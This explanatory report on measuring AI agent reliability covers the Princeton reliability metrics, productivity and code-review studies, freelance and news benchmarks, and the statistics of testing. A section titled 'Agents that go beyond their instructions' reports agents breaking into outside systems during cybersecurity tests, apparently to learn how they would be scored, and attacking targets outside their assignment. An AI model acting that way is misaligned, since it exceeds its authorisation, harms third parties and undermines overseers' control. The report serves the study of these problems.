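| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
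| At least one success in five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five attempts (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency (defined below) | 1 | 0.36 |

The erratic agent may have more potential, because it can sometimes do everything. Reinforcement learning could make its successes more frequent, although *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the gap between an agent's results on one attempt and on several doesn't predict how much training would achieve. But the steady agent is easier to use today.

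### What the framework borrows from engineering

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition can't yet be applied to AI agents. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, so what counts as a failure is unclear. Nobody can list all the requests and websites an agent will encounter, and its software and data keep changing.

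Instead, the researchers relied on the four concerns introduced at the start, which recur in the safety standards of several industries. Aviation regulators require flight-critical software to behave the same way each time (consistency), and they test sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration (robustness). Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor might fail, so that failures are at least foreseen (predictability). Aviation regulators also set stricter targets for worse failures, down to one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (safety). The researchers then turned each concern into scores between 0 and 1.

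### The formulas

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. At p = 0.8 the score is 0.6², or 0.36. With only a few runs, the measured score tends to be too high, because an agent can succeed five times in a row by luck. Over five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average.

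The consistency score also covers how the agent works. One part compares the types of action the agent takes in different runs, another compares the order of those actions, and a third measures how much its cost and running time vary.

Robustness is a ratio:

accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions

The score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its original accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.9. The researchers calculate separate scores for rewording, for faults such as a tool that times out, and for harmless changes such as a new date format.

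Predictability depends on the confidence an agent states after each task. Calibration is 1 minus the average difference between stated confidence and the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. If it stated 95% for every success and 30% for every failure, its calibration would drop to 0.90, but its discrimination would be perfect.

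The overall score uses the Brier score, which rewards both qualities. Here it is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The agent that always states 80% confidence gets 0.84, and the one that separates its successes from its failures gets 0.98.

The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

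A violation is a breach of a rule, such as opening an account without checking the customer's identity. Its severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high.

Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster behind good results elsewhere. Their safety score can also partly hide serious harm, because it combines frequency and severity. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks and one that does serious harm in 1% both score 0.99, so a buyer needs to see the two measures separately.

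### How they tested the models

The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). One of the two benchmarks was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that each have one correct answer and require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

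The protocol required five runs of each task, with random sampling switched off for models that supported this. GPT-4o reworded each task five ways, including typos and abbreviations like those of real users. For the fault test, software disrupted 20% of the agent's tool calls. After each task, the model rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for violations.

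### What they found

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results online. The scores below come from Princeton's GAIA page, *Benchmark*, and the pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Each cell lists the scores for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), in that order.

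| Measure | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9%, 33.2%, 62.8% | 20.5%, 60.3%, 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84, 0.58, 0.60 | 0.76, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.38, 0.81, 0.88 | 0.33, 0.73, 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.73, 0.80, 0.76 | 0.41, 0.57, 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.66, 0.73, 0.91 | 1.00, 0.87, 1.00 |
| Tasks without a violation | 99%, 100%, 99% | 36%, 95%, 94% |
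| Overall reliability | 0.69, 0.72, 0.79 | 0.70, 0.81, 0.89 |

Calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, improved most clearly. On GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Claude 3 Haiku's confidence was off by 62 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.5's by 12. Claude models were generally the best calibrated of the recent ones. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it will complete from those it will fail, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

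Rule violations became much less common. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its τ-bench tasks, while GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation for all models. Serious violations were rare.

Most models handled faults and changed formats well, but rewording still caused problems, especially on GAIA. An agent searching the open web can take completely different actions if it slightly misreads a request, while an airline agent has few actions to choose from.

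The high scores for coping with faults may be weak evidence that agents can handle them. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. With faults injected into 20% of calls, only about 2% of all calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would return a lasting error to the agent. Rabanser and colleagues say that their tests cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

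Consistency improved least. GPT-5.5's score of 0.60 on GAIA means two runs of the same question, picked at random from the five, ended differently about a quarter of the time. It used similar types of action from run to run (0.71) but in varying order (0.53), and its resource use typically varied by about half the average. GPT-5.5 was the worst case, however, and is not typical of strong models. Four others, with accuracies of 68.5% to 79.2%, scored 0.83 or 0.84, so their runs disagreed only about a tenth of the time.

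### Consistent failure

Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Another likely reason, and a simpler one, is that models get full marks for outcome consistency on tasks they fail every time. Claude 3 Haiku, which matched the best outcome consistency on GAIA, failed 87% of its runs there. A model with that accuracy can't score below about 0.55 for outcome consistency, however erratic it is, while one with GPT-5.5's accuracy could score as low as 0.07.

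*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as reproducible success. It sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs or never, and counts the agent as reliable only on the first group.

The τ-bench scores allow a similar count. The three accuracies in the table correspond to 16, 47 and 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs would give them. The published scores therefore seem to come from three runs of each task instead of five, and the consistency scores fit this too. Working backwards gives these numbers for the 26 tasks:

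| Model | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

Outcome consistency hardly rose because the number of tasks with mixed results barely fell. But an airline could have counted on GPT-5.5 for at least 18 of the tasks and on Claude 3 Haiku for at most three. For someone choosing what to delegate, that is a large gain in reliability, and it came mostly from higher accuracy. However, the five unpredictable tasks are hard to tell from the others until the agent fails one.

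### How well the conclusion holds up

In their headline result, Rabanser and colleagues compare the growth of accuracy with the growth of overall reliability, but the two scales aren't equivalent. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded on 17% of runs across both benchmarks and still scored 0.69 for reliability, so later models had much less room to improve on reliability. A fairer comparison is how much of the shortfall from a perfect score each new model removed. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, reliability hardly lagged on the customer service tasks in τ-bench, where the shortfall in accuracy fell by 48% and the shortfall in reliability by about 42%. It clearly lagged on the open-ended questions in GAIA, where the figures were 44% and 25%.

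Outcome consistency also counts for only a ninth of the overall score, and nearly all of GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.2 on GAIA came from robustness. The Brier score isn't independent of accuracy either, because an agent that always reports complete certainty gets a score equal to its accuracy. Some of the measured gain in reliability is therefore a gain in accuracy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts most of the Princeton measures but does not combine them. It recommends setting a minimum for each one before testing starts, so that a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another.

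Princeton also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. For GPT-5.5, this depends on which version of GPT-5.2 it is compared with. GPT-5.5 scored 0.79, while GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning scored 0.72, so Princeton may have used the version that reasoned at medium effort.

Some early figures were wrong. The preprint's formula scored a task's consistency as zero unless every run had the same outcome, so four successes in five runs counted the same as an even split. Four readers noticed the mistake. The researchers also found that agents could get the answers to the GAIA benchmark from an accessible file or from websites that had copied the benchmark. The researchers blocked access to both and added the newest models, and the overall pattern remained.

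Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, and a different one might change the results considerably, as OpenAI's memory features did on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-4o, which judged the violations, is older than most of the models it judged. It also wrote the rewordings, some of which changed the meaning. In one example from the paper, at a stronger level of rewording than the main results used, three checked bags became three bags in total, which a sensible agent might book differently. Sampling was also switched off, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would in normal use.

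Small differences on τ-bench mean little because the results cover only 26 tasks. For example, the drop from 95% to 94% of tasks without a violation comes from one run out of 78.

### Other tests from 2026

Studies with different tasks also find large gaps between what agents can do once and what they do every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents, ran each task three times. Agents solved only a third to a half as many tasks every time as they solved at least once. An agent that solved 50% of the tasks at least once would have solved 17% to 25% every time and had mixed results on another 25% to 33%.

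That gap is large, but much smaller than chance alone would produce. An agent with a 40% chance of success on every task would succeed at least once in three attempts on 78% of them and all three times on 6%, a twelvefold difference. As with GPT-5 in METR's tests, success depends a lot on which task the agent gets.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model on the Princeton tracker. It tests whether agents make the right decisions in analyses with several stages, and labels the tasks "go", "divert" or "stop". On the "stop" tasks, Astra's scores for succeeding at least once in three runs and for succeeding all three times were equal, so it either passed every run of a task or failed every run. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable models must vary more between runs. It doesn't show that Astra was dependable on every type of task, because consistency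 differed by agent and type of task. Claude Sonnet 5 was steadier on "stop" tasks than GLM-5.3-Flash, which did better on "go" tasks.

On the "divert" tasks, the agents' failures recurred from one attempt to the next. Eleven of the 13 agents got none of the tasks right on all three attempts, and the best managed 11%.

A test's pass mark also affects which agents look reliable. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives partial scores and normally sets the pass mark at 0.75. The ranking of agents by success on all three attempts stayed similar at 0.70 and 0.80 but changed noticeably at 0.90. A company that needs nearly perfect work may therefore prefer a different agent from the one at the top of the published table.

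None of these studies shows what happens when several things go wrong together. Rabanser and colleagues changed one condition at a time, so an agent could do well in every test and still fail when a customer words a request badly just as a tool stops responding. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) is designed to measure such combinations by varying the number of runs, the wording and the rate of faults together. It tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

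### Whether more capability would be enough

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that it will come with accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues say this is true only in the limit of perfect accuracy, where an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can safely claim to be certain every time. They compare it to fairness in machine learning, where a classifier that makes no mistakes can't treat one group worse than another, but that doesn't help anyone whose classifier does make mistakes. They also expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so that the best agents stay well short of perfect scores.

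We can calculate how unreliable an agent with a given accuracy could be. It is least consistent if it has the same chance of solving every task, and most consistent if it always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

| Accuracy | Chance of five successes in a row (pass^5) | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% to 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 33% to 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 77% to 95% | 0.81 |
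| 99% | 95% to 99% | 0.96 |

At 80% accuracy, the steady and erratic agents are 47 points apart, but at 99% they would be about four points apart. Most of the difference disappears well before an agent becomes perfect, so the objection is stronger than "only in the limit" suggests, at least for consistency.

The link between accuracy and reliability is weaker for the other dimensions. An agent may be right 99% of the time on a benchmark but much less often when users phrase the same requests in their own words. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other permanently deletes documents from a shared drive. Raising both to 99% would make the deletions rarer, but each one would do as much damage as before.

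## How reliable systems are in use

When people use AI at work, an error in its output usually does harm only if nobody catches it. But catching errors takes time, and saving time is often the reason for using AI. Researchers can therefore measure how often the output is wrong, how much work people do to check it, or how much more work gets finished. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A company may still gain from an AI that makes many errors if its staff spot them quickly, and one missed error may lose a company a great deal of money even if its AI makes few.

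### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A program tests each proposed fix. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of these problems. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the tests.

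The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which fixes came from people. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68% to allow for the reviewers' inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions, which makes a program harder to maintain.

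This doesn't mean half of the fixes were useless, because each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises a fix after a reviewer comments. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The automatic score measured how often the code passed the tests, but a project using these models would still have had to do a lot of reviewing and repair.

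### Time spent on a task

An imperfect fix from AI still saves time if repairing it is quicker than starting from scratch. METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025. According to *Measuring the impact of early 2025 AI*, a forum summary of the trial, 16 developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The times cover the whole task, including checking and correcting the AI's work.

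METR (2026) later published a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are compatible with AI making no difference.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The missing tasks are likely to be those on which AI helps most, so AI probably saved more time than the trial found. But the developers' enthusiasm is not a reliable guide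 to how much more, since those in the first trial had also expected to save time.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. The records covered 196,212 pull requests.

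Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI accounted for only part of that increase. He et al. compared each developer with colleagues in the same months and estimated that AI made developers about 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Other methods gave smaller effects, and developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Pull requests also became larger, which is evidence that developers didn't meet the target by splitting up their work.

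The number of pull requests grew faster than the number of people available to review them, and each reviewer's load doubled. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, AI review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Because the total had also grown 3.1-fold, these percentages give the following approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start:

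| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a reviewer's written comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than before, yet about nine times as many changes went in without any human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in open-source projects, where most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review.

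At the company, the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat or fell slightly, but this measure includes only mistakes that somebody noticed. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold for a typical AI user while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or for bugs in the new AI-written code. They found no sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on service failures or on how hard the code would be to maintain.

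AI helped most in newer code. Adopting it raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The original METR trial, in which AI slowed developers down, also used mature projects that they knew well, so the two results conflict less than they appear to from the headline figures.

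### From more code to more software

A completed pull request is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, comparing people who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With autocomplete and agents combined, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

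Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which software passes through a series of stages. Each stage needs both the work from the stage before and some human effort. The version they fitted to the data can be written as

output = (0.75 × X^−3 + 0.25 × H^−3)^(−1/3)

X is the amount of work arriving from the previous stage, and H is the human effort at this one. Both are 1 before AI. If H stays the same, doubling X raises output by 43%, and no increase in X can raise it by more than 59%. This is because extra code is a poor substitute for the people who have to deal with it (the elasticity of substitution is 0.25).

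Applying the formula again at each stage gives these results for autocomplete, which helps directly only with writing lines of code:

| Stage | Measured increase | Increase from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The formula fits these numbers well, but the researchers chose its two settings to match them, so the fit is not an independent test. The formula underestimates what agents achieve in the middle stages, probably because agents help there directly. The obstacle may therefore shift as agents take on more of the process.

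Besides checking for errors, people in these stages have to decide what to build, try it with users and agree when it is ready. The gap between 180% more commits and 30% more releases therefore doesn't measure how unreliable the code was.

Released software also needs people to use it. Before AI agents became common, developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month. In April 2026, they released about 100,000. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't increase, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people didn't find them.

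### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI can do entire paid projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. It uses 240 projects from the freelance site Upwork, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% (38 of 240), Opus 4.8 on 8.3% (20) and GPT-5.5 on 6.3% (15), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. All three models now have successors.

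This is a sixfold improvement, but the best of these agents still failed on more than four fifths of the work. Unlike in METR's software tasks, longer projects weren't harder for the models than shorter ones, so a client couldn't use a job's length to decide what to delegate.

The failures were also becoming harder to spot. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An automatic judge that the Center for AI Safety had tuned on earlier models accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did. A checker can catch this kind of fault only by opening the files in professional software, which agents still use badly. AI review may therefore be least reliable where expert review is most needed.

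Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that even a high score on such tests wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The index leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client, for example. But it also doesn't count work that a professional could finish in an hour, so an AI with a low score could still be quite useful as an assistant.

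### News and court filings

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure includes problems with sources as well as inaccuracies, so it is not an error rate, though it is often quoted as one. Sources were missing or misleading in 31% of the answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies. The broadcasters collected the answers in 2025, so the figures describe older versions of these products.

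Lawyers can check AI's output by looking up every case it cites, but some don't. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a false citation. It passed 500 cases in late 2025. Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so the database can't give an error rate, and it omits false citations that courts didn't notice. The growing total shows that the problem has persisted, but the error rate could still have fallen as more people used AI.

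### Agents that go beyond their instructions

A model can fail to do what the user wanted, for example by inventing a citation. An agent can also do something it had no permission to do while trying to complete a task. Better abilities reduce the first kind of failure but not necessarily the second, because an agent that is good at getting around obstacles may also get around the ones people put there on purpose.

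In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently to find out how the test would score them. Because the agents were exchanging messages, this was closer to one large failure than to 700 separate ones, so the share that joined in isn't a failure rate for agents in general.

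The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that people had misconfigured (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). These cases are less clear evidence that models disregard instructions, because the people who set the limits were partly at fault.

OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so 48% of the time, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time. A rate of zero is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because an agent that oversteps 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of never overstepping in 100 attempts.

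The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite trend. With OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, an early version of Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, TNW reported in September. Both results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. Astra may have learned to respect limits like those in OpenAI's test without learning to respect limits in general.

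OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved the release in September because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The press coverage gave no failure rate, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was. But OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, so its decision is better evidence than a company's claim that a product is safe.

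Reviewing an agent's finished work offers little protection against this kind of failure, because the damage may already be done by then. Companies have to restrict what an agent can access and watch it while it works, and both take people's time.

### When it pays to use an unreliable system

Using AI is worthwhile when the value of the correct work exceeds the cost of checking plus the cost of the errors that get through:

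p × v > c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L

Here p is the share of results that are correct, v is the value of a correct result, c is the cost of checking one result, d is the share of errors that the check catches, and L is the loss from an error that it misses.

Suppose a right answer is worth $20. Checking costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, and the company throws away the answers it finds to be wrong. This table gives the average gain or loss per answer, leaving out the price of the AI itself:

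| Share right | Missed error costs $200: unchecked | Missed error costs $200: checked | Missed error costs $20,000: unchecked | Missed error costs $20,000: checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −$2.00 | $9.00 | −$1,982 | −$387 |
| 99% | $17.80 | $14.40 | −$180 | −$25 |
| 99.9% | $19.78 | $14.94 | −$0.02 | $10.98 |

When a missed error costs $200, a company loses money on a system that is right 90% of the time unless somebody checks its work. If the system is right 99% of the time, the company is better off not checking. When a missed error costs $20,000, the company loses money on the 99% system even if somebody checks its work, so it should wait for a more accurate system or find a better way to check.

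The company gains by switching to AI only if the profit in the table is higher than what it already makes. If an employee could produce the same right answer for $11, the company would already be making $9 on each one, the same as with the 90% system and a check. It could then use that fairly accurate system every day without increasing its profits.

The result also depends on how carefully people check. If reviewers have twice as much to read and catch only 40% of errors instead of 80%, the gain from the 90% system falls from $9 to $1. He and his colleagues didn't measure how many errors reviewers caught. But at the company they studied, the median reviewer gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment, while the number of reviews with comments stayed the same.

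The price of the AI can matter too. The same company's monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, which works out at about $19 per pull request. This is still small compared with an engineer's pay. On the Remote Labor Index, researchers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it had always used the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average project's $633 value. Sorting the 38 acceptable results from the 202 unacceptable ones would have added to that cost.

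### Whether unreliability explains weak returns

In a November 2026 post, *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models, argues that AI's returns are weak mainly because it is unreliable. He has also written that a really large market will require "a different kind of AI that is reliable and trustworthy".

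There is some evidence that the returns have been weak. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), seven of 12 indicators showed no sign that AI was transforming the economy as of May. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, connected Marcus's criticism with a much-quoted MIT survey in which 95% of companies' AI pilots had reportedly failed. The survey is weaker evidence because it came before most of the models discussed here, and a failure rate doesn't by itself show why the pilots failed.

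Marcus's explanation is plausible wherever checking is slow or a missed error has serious consequences. This is true of legal work and most of the work in the Remote Labor Index. In these fields, checking can take up most of the time AI saves, even when most of its answers are right.

Spending on AI has nevertheless grown very fast. Sherwood News (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* that OpenAI's annualised revenue had more than tripled from $6 billion a year earlier. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Customers probably wouldn't keep increasing their spending this fast if the products were useless to them, but some companies may be buying because their managers have set targets or because they fear falling behind. The growth is evidence against the idea that generative AI is unravelling, but it doesn't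 show that customers are profiting from it.

Slow organisational change is the main rival explanation. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer told Eastwood that companies still use workflows designed before AI existed. He and his colleagues draw a comparison with the computers companies bought between the 1970s and 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised and trained their staff. In their own data, developers' output took about nine months to double after they started using AI.

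That delay could mean people were learning to use the tools, or that the tools were getting better. He and colleagues couldn't separate the two, because new models came out while use was rising. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who had started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The benefit stayed roughly level under two successive models, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. This suggests that the quality of the model had been limiting how much people benefited. The result supports Marcus's view that better AI was needed, but not his view that it has to be a different kind of AI, since Opus 4.5 was another language model.

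The two explanations also overlap, because companies keep many of their slow procedures because they can't trust the output. One way to separate them is to remove a check and see whether more errors get through. The company that He and colleagues studied did this on a large scale, and the share of its changes that were later undone didn't rise. Some of its human review may therefore have been unnecessary, in which case habit was slowing the company more than unreliability was. But this is unusually safe to try in software, because developers can usually undo a bad change. If a law firm stopped checking its citations, its mistakes would reach a court before the firm found them.

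## How to tell whether the gap is closing

It is harder to show that an AI system has become more reliable than to show that it has become more capable. As a system improves, it fails less often, so testers need more trials to find any failures. A few faulty tests can then produce more apparent failures than the system's real errors do.

### Counting errors

A system that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy goes from 100 errors per 1,000 tasks to 10. Improving from 99% to 99.9% takes it from 10 errors to 1. Each change removes nine errors in ten, but on an accuracy chart the first looks ten times as large. Whether the number of errors removed or the share removed is the better measure depends on the user. If a company's staff correct every error, the first change saves them 90 corrections and the second only 9. The second may matter more to a company that wants to stop checking the system's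 work.

Error counts make progress look slow when a system still fails most of the time. When OpenAI's agents went from 13% to 35% success on research tasks of four to eight hours, their successes nearly tripled, but their failures fell by only a quarter. The odds, or successes per failure, give a fairer picture at both ends of the scale:

| Change in success rate | Successes multiplied by | Failures divided by | Odds multiplied by |
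|---|---|---|---|
| 13% to 35% | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 90% to 99% | 1.1 | 10 | 11 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 1.01 | 10 | 10 |

### How many trials it takes

Suppose a system fails each independent trial with probability f. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

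f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one fails.

A system that only just meets the standard will probably fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.1%, it has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Even a system that fails a tenth as often has only a 74% chance.

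Comparing two models also gets harder as they improve. Testers need fewer than 60 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate has halved from 50% to 25%. They need about 4,700 runs of each if the rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%.

METR's suite has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR runs each task six times, but the runs aren't independent, because an agent that succeeds at a task once will often succeed every time. If each task counts as one trial, a perfect record shows only that the agent fails less than about 10% of such tasks, whereas a perfect record on 186 independent runs would put the failure rate below 1.6%.

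*How to game the METR plot* argues that just 14 tasks largely determined the METR results people discussed in 2025. Even a perfect score on 14 tasks would rule out only failure rates above 19%. The post also notes that the task topics are public, so a developer could train for them, even by accident. The newer suite helped only briefly, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes it as nearly saturated.

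Writing and timing enough long tasks would be expensive. If one person attempted each of 3,000 eight-hour tasks, they would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work, and cost $3.6 million at $150 an hour. Running a model on the same tasks might cost around $110,000, if Redwood Research's estimate of 3% of the human cost applies. Companies could avoid much of the expense by testing agents on work their staff are doing anyway, but somebody would then have to judge the results.

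### What a score near 100% means

Running more trials doesn't help if the tests are wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark described earlier. It chose problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share may be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems.

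If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. In practice the limit is looser, because a correct solution may happen to match what the tests look for. But a model that scores 95% has passed 475 problems, including at least 57 of the 82 with faulty tests. It could have been lucky many times or seen the accepted solutions before. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A score near 100% may therefore be better evidence of memorization than of reliability.

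Faulty tests also hide improvement. Suppose the tests for 2% of a benchmark's problems reject every correct solution, and a model fails 1% of the remaining problems. Its measured failure rate is about 3%. If its successor fails 0.1% of the remaining problems, the measured rate falls to about 2.1%. The new model makes a tenth as many real errors, but its score improves by less than one percentage point.

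Testers can review the failures by hand, which takes less work as failures become rare. But reviewing only the failures makes a model look too good, because it finds the correct answers that the tests rejected and misses the wrong answers they accepted. Such false passes can be common; open-source maintainers, for example, would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed their tests. Testers therefore need to check a random sample of the passes too. By the 3/n rule, if 300 randomly chosen passes are all sound, the share of false passes is probably below 1%.

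### The gap as a delay

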